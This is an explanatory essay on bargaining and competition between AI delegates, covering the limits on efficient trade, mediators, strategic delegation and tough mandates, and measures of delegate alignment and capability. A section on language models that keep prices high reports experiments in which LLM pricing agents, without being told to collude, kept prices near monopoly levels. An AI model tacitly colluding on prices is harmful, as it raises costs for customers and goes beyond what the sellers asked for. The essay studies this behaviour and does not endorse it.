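Delegates may also fail to play any equilibrium. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies traders who think only one or two steps ahead, as people often do in unfamiliar games. A one-step trader assumes that the other side's offer could be anything from 0 to 1,200 euros, which is too optimistic, so it shades its own offer too much. With Ana and Ben's numbers, two such traders complete only deals worth at least 600 euros, and efficiency falls to 50%. A two-step trader expects to face a one-step trader, so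 it makes more generous offers. Two of them reach about 92% efficiency, more than in the best equilibrium. So whether an LLM delegate is too optimistic or too pessimistic about its opponent could matter as much as its loyalty.

### Any bargaining procedure is equivalent to a mediator

Delegates might miss fewer good deals if they used a procedure other than sealed offers. They could exchange messages for hours, take turns making offers or explain their reasons. A result called the *revelation principle* makes it possible to find out whether any procedure could help without examining every one.

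A mediator can reproduce the deals and prices of any equilibrium of any procedure by privately asking both sides for their limits, working out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carrying out the result. This requires honest reports, which are an equilibrium with the mediator. If Ben could gain by reporting 800 when his limit is 900, he could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if his limit were 800, so he wouldn't have been in equilibrium there.

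For the sealed offers above, the equivalent mediator arranges a deal only if the buyer's reported limit exceeds the seller's by at least 300 euros. It sets the price by adding 600 euros to the sum of the two limits and dividing by three. Neither side needs to shade its report, because the mediator's rule already includes the shading. A mediator who receives honest reports can achieve anything that delegates can achieve in equilibrium by haggling, so finding the best such mediator is enough to show the best that delegates can do.

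### Why even the best mediator misses deals

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the best mediator still falls short of the first-best. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller who each know only their own limit and care about their expected gain in money. The limits are statistically independent, every value in each party's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap. Under these conditions, no procedure has all four of the following properties:

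1. The parties play an equilibrium, so neither can gain by acting as if its limit were different.
2. Either party may refuse to take part, so each must expect at least as much as without a deal, whatever its limit.
3. The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no money from outside.
4. The parties trade whenever the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's, and never when it is lower.

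In outline, the proof shows that a mediator has to pay to get honest reports. It can, for example, charge Ben the limit that Ana reports and pay Ana the limit that Ben reports. Ben's report then affects whether there is a deal but not what he pays, so he has no reason to lie, and neither does Ana. But if Ben's limit is 900 euros and Ana's is 720, Ben pays 720 and Ana receives 900. Each gains the full surplus of 180 euros, and the mediator has to cover the 180 euro difference between the payments.

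A cleverer payment scheme doesn't help. Someone with a limit of 900 could always claim 890, pay what a person with that limit pays, and get a bicycle worth 10 euros more to him. To keep him honest, the mediator must let him expect at least that much. Adding up these steps from the lowest limit gives Ben's expected gain *U*(*v*), where *P*(*t*) is the probability of a deal if his limit is *t*:

*U*(*v*) = *U*(0) + ∫ *P*(*t*) d*t* from 0 to *v*

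If every worthwhile deal happens, *P*(*t*) is the chance that Ana's limit is below *t*, which is *t*. Ben must expect at least *v*²/2, or 1/6 on average over his possible limits. Ana also needs 1/6 on average, for a total of 1/3, but the deals create a surplus of only 1/6. In euros, the two sides need 400 per meeting, but the deals create only 200.

For other distributions, the shortfall is the integral of *F*(*t*)(1 − *G*(*t*)) over the range where the limits overlap. *F*(*t*) is the chance that the seller's limit is below *t*, and 1 − *G*(*t*) is the chance that the buyer's is above it. Both are positive inside the overlap, so the shortfall is always greater than zero.

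The mediator can break even only by giving up some deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies that, for Ana and Ben, the gain in completed deals must average at least 600 euros. If every worthwhile deal went through, it would average only 400. Dropping the deals with the smallest gains raises the average while sacrificing the least total gain, and dropping those below 300 euros raises it to exactly 600. Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium drops the same deals, so no other procedure can achieve more than 84% of the possible gains in equilibrium. Crawford's two-step traders exceeded 84% only because each was wrong about the other.

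Efficient trade can be possible when the theorem's conditions don't hold. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then achieves every worthwhile deal, because neither side can have a limit close to that price. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that a euro is worth the same to someone whether or not they own the good. They find that efficient trade can then be possible, for instance if people's preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information.

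### A well-meaning assistant faces the same ceiling

Suppose Ana and Ben replace their delegates with one shared assistant designed to maximize their total gain. It asks both for their limits and, if the reported limits allow a deal, sets the price halfway between them. Although the assistant serves both users, this is still Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, with the users' reports in place of the offers. If Ben would pay up to 900, his best report is 700. As before, efficiency is at most 84%.

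The assistant could get honest answers by promising to arrange only deals with a combined gain of at least 300 euros. It must then turn down a deal when Ben reports 900 and Ana reports 720, even though their reports show that both would welcome one. This promise is harder to keep for an assistant meant to help both users, but if it makes exceptions, users will learn to misstate their limits again.

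The 16% loss therefore comes from hidden information rather than from the delegates' loyalty. Any planner that relies on voluntary reports, lets the parties walk away and adds no money faces the same loss. The users' self-interest also contributes, since they would tell the truth if they cared about each other's gains as much as their own. But making the assistant care about both users doesn't change what each user wants from it.

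A profit-seeking assistant does much worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite also derive the best strategy for a broker who controls the trade and keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. For Ana and Ben, the broker would complete only deals worth at least 600 euros. Efficiency would be 50%, and the broker would keep half of the surplus from those deals. Two loyal delegates in their best equilibrium would leave Ana and Ben with more than three times as much as the broker would.

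### How low the ceiling can get

The ceiling depends on how the limits are distributed. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure always achieves at least half of the first-best surplus, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Before this, the best proven guarantee was 31.7%, and in the worst known case the best procedure achieved 73.6%. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) and *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) prove the same guarantee for broader classes of markets.

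The guarantee applies only to the best procedure for each distribution, and that procedure may be complicated. A simpler procedure is to toss a coin to decide whose delegate makes a final offer. For Ana and Ben, this gives 75%. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* cites a proof that the coin toss always achieves at least 1/π, or about 32%, and examples in which it achieves less than 47%.

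Hidden limits matter much less when there are many buyers and sellers, because one trader's offer is less likely to affect the price and a trader who shades its offer risks losing the deal to a competitor. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) studies how quickly the loss shrinks as a market grows. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) cites a result for six buyers and six sellers whose limits follow the same distribution as Ana's and Ben's, where the best procedure achieves 99.31% of the possible gains. Delegates that bargain over a salary or a one-off contract are therefore much more exposed to this problem than delegates that buy standard goods.

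### Mediators that ask about preferences

A mediator may need to know more than a price limit. Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide a stock of goods, and get nothing if they disagree. A standard choice is the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division that maximizes the product of their gains. To find it, the mediator has to ask how much each of them would value different shares, which again gives them a reason to lie.

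Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, gives an example in which a share *s* of the goods is worth √*s* to one party, here Ana, and *s* to the other, Ben. Ana is risk-averse, so she would rather have half the goods for certain than toss a coin for all of them. With honest reports, the mediator maximizes the product of their gains, √*s*(1 − *s*), which gives Ana 1/3 and Ben 2/3. Ana gets less because even a small share is worth a lot to her. If her delegate claims that a share is worth only *s* to her, the mediator maximizes *s*(1 − *s*) and gives her half. The product of their true gains then falls from 0.385 to 0.354.

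Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that each side does best by claiming to be risk-neutral when there is a single good to divide and the mediator accepts only risk-averse or risk-neutral preferences. This holds whatever a side's true preferences are and whatever the other side reports. Both sides therefore make the same claim, and the mediator divides the good equally, as it could have done without any reports.

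When there are several goods and each side can also lie about which ones it prefers, the outcome is harder to predict. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that some equilibria give the parties what they would have if each had received half of everything and then traded at market prices, which is efficient despite the lies. But the parties may not reach such an equilibrium, and *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) notes that misreporting can lead to a division that is worse for both sides than another available one. Even with a single good, Gómez shows that if the mediator accepts any claim about risk, both sides can demand so much that the mediator has to toss a coin for everything.

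Sobel's efficient equilibria don't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because in his game each side's report is the best reply to the report the other side actually makes. The delegates bargaining over the bicycle know only how likely each possible limit is, so they can't adjust their offers to the other side's actual limit.

### Four ways around the theorem

If a mediator can verify both sides' limits, it doesn't need to reward honesty. Like the all-knowing planner, it can set any price between the limits and complete every worthwhile deal, so efficiency is 100%.

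Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with procedures that are efficient without outside money, but some people expect to lose from them, so participation has to be compulsory. For Ana and Ben, the mediator could charge Ben an amount equal to Ana's limit and pay Ana an amount equal to Ben's, as before, and cover the average shortfall of 200 euros by charging each of them a fee of 100. Ben would then rather stay away if his limit is below about 490 euros. With a limit of 300, for example, he expects to gain only 37.50 from trading, which is less than the fee.

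As with the clinic's fee, Ana and Ben would both agree to the fee if they signed up before they knew their limits. Each would then expect to gain 100 euros after paying it, compared with 84 in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. A platform could charge the fee as a subscription, as long as users can't cancel when they learn they have little to gain.

An outside party could pay the subsidy of 200 euros per meeting. That equals the whole first-best surplus, while the recovered deals add only 31 euros of surplus. The money goes to Ana and Ben, so it isn't wasted, but someone has to raise it. The subsidy also might not work in practice. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) reports experiments with a bonus for reaching a deal. Even when the bonus was large enough to make honest offers the best strategy whatever the other side did, people kept shading their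 offers.

*Shared ownership at the start.* Cramton and colleagues consider an object that several people own, where one of them has to buy out the others. If Ana and Ben each own half of the bicycle, neither knows in advance who will buy. Exaggerating its value helps Ana if she sells but costs her money if she buys. These incentives partly cancel out, so the mediator needs less money to get them both to report honestly.

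When two owners' values for an asset are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, an efficient buyout is possible as long as neither owns more than 79% of it. Equal shares always make an efficient buyout possible. Most things people buy from each other have a single owner, which always rules one out, so shared ownership helps only in some markets.

Shared ownership could help with scarce slots, though. Cramton and colleagues discuss a proposal to allocate landing slots at busy airports by lottery. The airlines' chances in the lottery are a kind of shared ownership, so letting them bid against each other before the draw would be more efficient. After the draw, each slot has a single owner, and private limits can again prevent good deals when airlines try to resell.

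### Would an assistant that knows its users do better?

A shared assistant may have read years of its users' messages, purchases and searches, so it might know their limits without asking. Rough estimates could be enough. If Ben's data show that the most he would pay is between 800 and 1,000 euros, and Ana's show that the least she would accept is between 550 and 750, a price of 775 works for both.

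But most of these data also come from the users, who can change what they share. Suppose the assistant splits the difference between its two estimates. If Ben lowers its estimate of his limit by one euro, he saves 50 cents, as long as the estimate stays above Ana's. So he has a reason not to mention that he got a raise, that someone stole his old bicycle or that he needs a new one by Monday. He might also ask about cheaper models that he doesn't intend to buy. His messages are then another voluntary report, and the ceiling applies again. The assistant would do well with data that users shared before they understood how it would use them, but this would work only once, because users could then change what they share.

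Evidence from other people is harder to manipulate. If a shop has offered Ben the same bicycle for 750 euros, he will show the assistant the quote, since it proves that he won't pay more. If such quotes are easy to get and Ben doesn't show one, the assistant can guess that his limit is higher. But his limit also depends on how much he likes the bicycle, which no document can verify.

Secrecy would also cause problems outside the negotiation. If Ben told the shared assistant about the theft and the Monday deadline, it could rearrange his week, but telling it would weaken his position against Ana. He could safely tell a loyal delegate both facts if it kept them from her side. The shared assistant might therefore end up with less information about its users than the loyal delegates it replaced.

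## What happens when each side can make its delegate more aggressive?

So far, every delegate has wanted what its principal wants. But a principal can sometimes do better by giving its delegate goals the principal doesn't share. Suppose Ana would sell her bicycle for 720 euros, Ben would pay up to 900, and both know this. If Ana's delegate will walk away from any price below 840, and Ben knows that too, he does best to pay 840. If he were bargaining with Ana herself, he could have held out for a lower price, because she would rather sell at 750 than not at all.

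Making a delegate more aggressive is a form of *strategic delegation*, which means giving a delegate goals that differ from its principal's because opponents will respond to them. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how bargainers can gain by giving up their freedom to concede. Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987), and Sklivas (1987) applied the idea to owners who hire managers. Such a delegate isn't loyal in the strict sense, although its principal chooses its goals out of self-interest.

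### Two firms that choose how much to produce

Suppose two firms make the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. Let the highest price any customer would pay exceed the cost of a unit by 1. If the firms produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, each unit sells for 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ above cost, so firm 1's profit is *q*₁(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂). A loyal delegate maximizes this by producing (1 − *q*₂)/2. When both delegates are loyal, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9.

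Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, let each owner reward its manager for a mix of profit and sales revenue. A manager who cares about revenue acts as if each unit cost less than it really does. Call this imaginary discount *s*₁ for firm 1 and *s*₂ for firm 2. Firm 1's delegate now produces (1 + *s*₁ − *q*₂)/2, and firm 2's delegate cuts its own output in response, because the extra units have pushed the price down. Solving for both outputs gives

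*q*₁ = (1 + 2*s*₁ − *s*₂)/3

firm 1's true profit = (1 − *s*₁ − *s*₂)(1 + 2*s*₁ − *s*₂)/9

If only firm 1 does this, its best discount is 1/4. It then produces 1/2 and earns 1/8, while firm 2 cuts its output to 1/4 and earns 1/16. But firm 2's owner can do the same. Each owner's best discount is (1 − d)/4, where d is the other owner's discount, so in equilibrium both choose 1/5. Each firm then produces 2/5 and earns 2/25, or 0.08, which is less than the 1/9 it earned when both delegates were loyal. If only one owner went back to a loyal delegate, that owner would earn even less, about 0.071.

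The customers' gain is half the square of total output:

| | Output per firm | Profit per firm | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two loyal delegates** | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| **Two aggressive delegates** | 2/5 | 2/25 | 8/25 | 12/25 |
| **Planner who counts only the firms** | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| **Planner who counts everyone** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The owners are in the same position as Ana and Ben with their appointment slots, but here customers benefit from the owners' loss. Total welfare rises from 4/9 to 12/25, close to the first-best of 1/2. If one firm has lower costs, aggressive delegates also shift production towards it, which saves resources. As the number of firms grows, owners go back to rewarding profit alone.

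The effect of delegation also depends on the order of moves. In *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011), firms commit to their quantities one after another, and delegation helps the late movers and hurts the early ones. With two firms and the numbers above, delegation raises the second mover's profit from 1/16 to 1/12 and lowers the first mover's from 1/8 to 1/18.

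### Rivals have to know about the instructions

An aggressive delegate helps its owner only because the rival produces less in response. If firm 2's delegate doesn't know about firm 1's new instructions, it keeps producing 1/3. Firm 1 then produces 1/2 at a margin of 1/6 and earns 1/12, which is less than it would earn with a loyal delegate. When instructions are secret, neither owner gains from aggression, and both firms go back to producing 1/3.

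Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, and expect managers to learn them through repeated dealings anyway. AI delegates are less certain to know each other's instructions, because a principal can rewrite a prompt between deals, or announce tough instructions and give mild ones. Aggressive instructions may also make little difference. In Project Deal, a trial marketplace of AI agents, they had only a weak effect.

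An owner can also protect itself by ordering its delegate to produce 1/3, whatever the rival does. The rival then gains nothing from an aggressive delegate, because the owner's output won't shrink in response. But a delegate with a fixed order can't respond when demand changes, and responding to such changes is a large part of its job.

### Tough mandates can prevent a deal

When two delegates negotiate, tougher bargaining can destroy the surplus instead of passing it to their customers. Suppose Ana will sell for no less than 400 euros, and the most Ben will pay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,200. Ben's delegate knows Ana's minimum and makes the only offer. It offers just over 400 whenever Ben would pay that much, so every worthwhile deal goes through, but Ana gains almost nothing.

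Now Ana publicly and irrevocably instructs her delegate to refuse anything below 800 euros. Ben's delegate then offers 800 if he would pay that much, and the result is the same as when Ana's delegate made the final offer. She gains 133 euros on average, but the missed deals cut the average surplus from 267 euros to 200, so efficiency is 75%.

*Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* studies a seller who bargains through an intermediary while the buyer bargains in person. If everyone is risk-neutral and the contract is a binding commitment, the seller can gain substantially by setting a minimum price and paying the intermediary a commission on anything above it.

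The danger is greater when both sides can commit. In the earlier case, Ana would accept 720 euros, Ben would pay 900 and both know it. Each can give their delegate either a flexible mandate or a tough one that demands 120 of the 180 euros of surplus. They choose at the same time, and the delegates then learn both mandates. Two flexible delegates split the surplus equally.

| | Ben's mandate is flexible | Ben's mandate is tough |
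|---|---|---|
| **Ana's mandate is flexible** | Ana 90, Ben 90 | Ana 60, Ben 120 |
| **Ana's mandate is tough** | Ana 120, Ben 60 | No deal |

In two of the equilibria, one side is tough and the other gives way, and no surplus is lost. But each side wants to be the tough one. If nothing settles who that will be, there is a third equilibrium in which each side is tough with probability *p*. Both mandates must then be equally good on average:

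120(1 − *p*) = 90(1 − *p*) + 60*p*, so *p* = 1/3

Both are tough in one case out of nine, so efficiency is 89%, and each side expects 80 euros instead of 90. If a tough mandate demands 150 euros instead of 120, *p* rises to 2/3. The deal then fails in four cases out of nine, and each side expects only 50 euros. Greedier mandates fail more often because the other side gets so little by giving way. (Binding commitments can also help both sides, for example if Ana and Ben each promise to hold one appointment slot provided the other does.)

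Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models commitments that a bargainer can abandon at a cost. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. Dutta represents familiarity by assuming that they won't stick to a plan if another would suit both better. Without this assumption, agreement takes time in some equilibria. Two delegates meeting for the first time are probably closer to this second case.

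### Secret or revisable mandates

In bargaining, unlike in the quantity game, a tough mandate can be useful even when it is secret. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, recall an earlier result about secret contracts that cannot be changed. Delegates with such contracts can reach any equilibrium the principals could have reached themselves, including one that rests on a threat the principals would not carry out.

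Suppose Ana's mandate is secret and Ben's delegate expects it to set a minimum of 800 euros. Ben's delegate then offers 800, and Ana loses nothing if she did set that minimum. If it expects no minimum, it offers just over 400, and a minimum of 800 would only lose Ana the sale. Ana could choose between these outcomes if her mandate were public, but when it is secret, the outcome depends on what Ben's delegate believes.

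If Ana can revise the mandate, Ben may refuse 800 euros and wait for her to lower the minimum. Bester and Sákovics (2001) analyse this problem in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, where an intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate its contract with the seller. Renegotiation takes time, and this delay preserves part of the commitment. If the players are patient enough, the seller always gains from delegating. But the gain shrinks when it is easier to search for another trading partner, and AI delegates are meant to make that search easier. A principal who can change a prompt instantly also lacks the delay that makes the commitment credible.

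### Sellers may prefer a softer delegate

Fershtman and Judd find that owners want less aggressive delegates when firms choose prices instead of quantities. Suppose two shops sell similar products. Each sells 33 items a day, minus two for every euro of its own profit margin per item, plus one for every euro of the other shop's margin. If both delegates are loyal, each chooses a margin of 11 euros, so each shop sells 22 items and earns 242 euros a day.

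Now each owner penalizes its delegate for high sales. This leads the delegate to raise its price, and the other delegate responds by raising its own. In equilibrium, both margins are 12 euros, and each shop sells 21 items and earns 252 euros. Both owners earn more, but their customers are worse off. The instructions again have to be visible, because a rival won't respond to instructions it doesn't know about.

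Sellers that meet repeatedly may keep prices high without giving their delegates special instructions. Suppose several sellers each earn 20 euros a round at a high price and 8 at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the others earns 34 euros for one round, after which everyone charges the competitive price permanently. Undercutting therefore gains 14 euros now and loses 12 in every later round. A loyal delegate keeps its price high if it weights the next round's profit at least 14/26, or 54%, as heavily as this round's. If the others notice an undercut only half the time, this threshold rises to 70%. Economists call such restraint *tacit collusion* because it doesn't require an agreement.

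### Language models that keep prices high

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether LLM agents would do this. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92. The agents didn't know the demand formula, but each saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for its own next round. They couldn't communicate, weren't told to collude, and weren't told that their competitor was an AI.

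Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit. One repeated that goal, while the other added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds with the prompt that mentioned undercutting. The prompt that repeated the profit goal led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

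When an agent with the undercutting reminder in its prompt competed against one without it, the agent with the reminder charged less and earned more. But two agents that both had the reminder earned less than two that both lacked it, so the first result doesn't make the prompt with the reminder the better choice for a seller.

Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset old runs to an earlier round and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price was 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small, but they show that the plans influenced prices.

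The result also held for GPT-5.2, which Fish and colleagues tested in February 2026 using the prompt without the reminder. The average price was 1.79, and each seller earned 27.2 per round, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under a monopoly. LLM agents can also keep profits up when they choose quantities rather than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms that could sell several goods divided the market between them, the opposite of what aggressive delegates did in the two-firm example.

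### Do high prices survive when sellers differ?

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that high prices depend on the sellers being alike. They used an open-source DeepSeek model in a similar market, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each condition. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one agent was prompted to ignore future profits, and to 7% when one agent could not see its rival's past prices. An LLM agent facing Q-learning, a simpler learning algorithm, never settled on a stable high price. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely changed the markup (21%).

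In these experiments, patience was just a number in the prompt, and researchers have varied it the same way in supply-chain bargaining. Milder wording may not be enough to change agents' behavior. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents whose prompts included the undercutting reminder that earlier profit was preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69.

Keppo and colleagues also report that high prices fade as sellers are added, from 36% above the competitive price with three sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. But they compare all these prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Competition among more sellers would push the price lower than that. Recalculating the benchmarks from their demand formula gives a different picture:

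| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

The last column shows how far the agents moved from the competitive price towards the monopoly price. More sellers still help customers once there are more than three, but five agents charged about 15% more than the competitive price for five sellers, not 3%. (Their prices hadn't settled, so the table uses the lowest price in the final round, averaged over the runs.)

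*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared AI providers in a market of four sellers, with profits in the same proportions as in the undercutting example. Each seller used a provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, and each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn compared with competition, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none of it, because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers.

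Mixing models did not by itself reduce this share. Only the market with one agent from each provider was significantly less profitable than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini started with high prices and the others followed. But Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took some of its customers. A seller might therefore want a delegate that follows others' high prices rather than setting them first, but if every seller chose such a delegate, none would raise prices first.

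How a seller runs its agent may matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of both prices and chose a price each round could keep prices high. When agents received summaries and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from, two such agents moved towards the competitive price. A seller might choose the second method simply because it needs fewer calls to the model.

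All these markets are simulations with simple demand and no new competitors, so they can't show how much real prices would rise. They do show that a seller's agent can keep prices high even if the seller didn't ask for that.

### Counting only the principals, or everyone

The demand formula for Fish and colleagues' market can also be used to calculate how much customers gain. Per 100 potential customers, raising the price from the competitive to the monopoly level increases the sellers' combined profit from 45 to 67 but cuts the customers' gain from 72 to 33. The table compares the effects of this price increase with those of the two kinds of aggressive delegate. Under "principals only", 100% is the most the principals could gain together.

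| Change | Efficiency, principals only | Efficiency, everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Firms choosing quantities make their delegates aggressive | 89% → 64% | 89% → 96% |
| Ana and Ben start using mandates that demand 120 of 180 euros | 100% → 89% | 100% → 89% |
| Pricing agents move from the competitive to the monopoly price | 66% → 100% | 99% → 85% |

The two columns match only for the bicycle, because that deal affects nobody but Ana and Ben, and aggressive mandates do harm there by either measure. In the two markets, customers are on the other side of the trade, so what hurts the sellers as a group helps sellers and customers combined, and vice versa.

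## Is the loss caused by conflicting interests or by agents' mistakes?

Delegates can do worse than a planner because their principals want incompatible things, or because the delegates choose badly. Better models could reduce the losses from bad choices but not those from conflicting interests, so the size of each matters. Sourbut and colleagues offer a way to separate the two kinds of loss.

### Four measures for a group of delegates

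Their model, a *delegation game*, pairs each principal with one delegate, and only the delegates act. Principal and delegate each give every possible outcome a score, and their scores may differ. Four measures, each between 0 and 1, describe the group:

- *Individual alignment* compares a delegate's scores with its principal's. One subtracts the average from each set of scores, rescales both sets to the same size, and takes 1 minus half the distance between them. The result is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones, so a loyal delegate has an individual alignment of 1.
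- *Individual capability* measures how well a delegate responds to what the others do. If its options would give it between 0 and 10 points and it picks one that gives 8, its capability is 0.8.
- *Collective alignment* compares each delegate's scores with the group's total in a similar way, with more weight on delegates that have more at stake. It is 1 only if all the delegates want the same thing.
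- *Collective capability* measures how far the delegates get beyond the worst result that self-interest could lead to. If none of them makes mistakes, it is 0 in the worst equilibrium and 1 when they match the planner.

Ana's and Ben's delegates each hold several appointment slots. Both delegates are perfectly loyal and skilled, so individual alignment and individual capability are both 1. Collective alignment is calculated from Ana's and Ben's scores for the four outcomes, measured relative to the average wait of 3 days. Ana's scores are +1, −2, +2 and −1, and Ben's are +1, +2, −2 and −1. They agree about the two outcomes in which both delegates do the same thing and disagree about the other two. With the distance that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, collective alignment is 1 − √0.8, or about 0.11. Collective capability is 0 because the delegates end up in the worst equilibrium.

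Delegates that are perfectly loyal and skilled can still waste almost everything their principals could gain. Suppose each principal gets 95 points if both delegates hold one slot and 5 points if both hold several. If only one delegate holds several, its principal gets 100 and the other gets 0. Holding several adds 5 points for a delegate's own principal whatever the other delegate does, so both delegates do it and each principal gets 5 points instead of 95. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in such games can come arbitrarily close to the full range of possible scores.

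Nearly identical interests don't guarantee a good result. In the traveller's dilemma, two delegates each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number in points. If the numbers differ, the delegate who named the lower one also takes 2 points from the other. Their scores never differ by more than 4 points. Yet each wants to name one less than the other, and in the only equilibrium both name 2.

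### Separating mistakes from conflict

Sourbut and colleagues use three of the measures to limit how much the principals can lose on average:

average loss ≤ disloyalty + *r* · [(*W*₀ − *W*ₑ) + (1 − *CC*) · (*W*\* − *W*₀)] + remainder

Here *W*\* is the delegates' average score under the planner, *W*₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium, and *W*ₑ is the worst average that their mistakes allow. *CC* is collective capability. The difference *W*₀ − *W*ₑ is the largest loss that mistakes can cause, while *W*\* − *W*₀ is the loss from conflicting interests or from settling on a bad equilibrium. The disloyalty term adds up the shortfalls in individual alignment, and *r* converts the delegates' scores to the principals' scale. For Ana and Ben, only the conflict term is above zero, and it equals the 2 days that each of them loses.

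The remainder covers differences in scale between the delegates' scores and their principals' values. Suppose the clinic's last slot is worth 100 euros to Ana and 20 to Ben, but each delegate scores it as 1 point. Both delegates are fully aligned with their principals, since rescaling a score doesn't change which outcome a delegate prefers. But if they tried to maximize their combined points, they would have no reason to give the slot to Ana rather than Ben.

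Small mistakes can cause large losses. Suppose two delegates get 10 points each if both choose A. If one chooses B, however, the other gets only 1 point for choosing A, 0.95 for choosing B and nothing for a third option. When both choose B, each has an individual capability of 0.95 because it gets 95% of the most it could get given the other's choice, yet together they get 1.9 points instead of 20.

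Mistakes can also reduce the loss, but the bound doesn't reflect this because it covers only the worst outcome that mistakes allow. If Ana's delegate mistakenly books no extra slots, Ana waits 5 days and Ben waits 1, so their total wait falls from 8 days to 6.

Sourbut and colleagues checked the bound on randomly generated games, without AI agents. They fixed three of the four measures at 0.9 and generated 25 games, with about ten outcomes each, for each value of the fourth. The principals did better as any of the measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. The pattern also held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the bound became looser. They also estimated the measures from limited observations, as one would have to do in a real market, and found this much easier for alignment than for capability.

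### Fifty agents on two identical roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested LLM agents in a game where conflicting interests cause almost no loss. Fifty commuters choose between two identical roads every morning. A road with *n* commuters takes 20 + 80*n*/50 minutes. If a share *p* of the commuters use the first road, the average travel time is

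*p*(20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*)(20 + 80(1 − *p*)) = 60 + 160(*p* − ½)²

Average travel time is lowest when half the commuters take each road and everyone needs 60 minutes. A commuter who alone switched roads would then need 61.6 minutes, so the planner's split is also an equilibrium. On Pigou's two roads, by contrast, loyal drivers always leave the planner's split.

No other equilibrium is much worse. Whatever the others do, the times one commuter would need on the two roads add up to 121.6 minutes, because each of the others is always on one road or the other. Any commuter can therefore guarantee itself an average of 60.8 minutes by choosing a road with a coin toss, so no equilibrium can have a higher average. Conflict and poor coordination can thus add at most 0.8 minutes per commuter, and any further loss comes from mistakes.

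The commuters were 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which ran without extended reasoning. Each agent saw the rules, its own roads and travel times for the last five days, and that day's traffic broadcast. The prompt also asked it to think about how other drivers might react to the same information. The agents couldn't communicate. Ezaki and colleagues compared four broadcasts, with ten runs of 60 days each:

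| Daily broadcast | Average travel time (minutes) | Agents who changed roads each day | Agents who chose the road that was emptier the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71.5 | 66% | 69% |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 64.4 | 71% | 54% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others might follow it | 94.8 | 7% | 4% |

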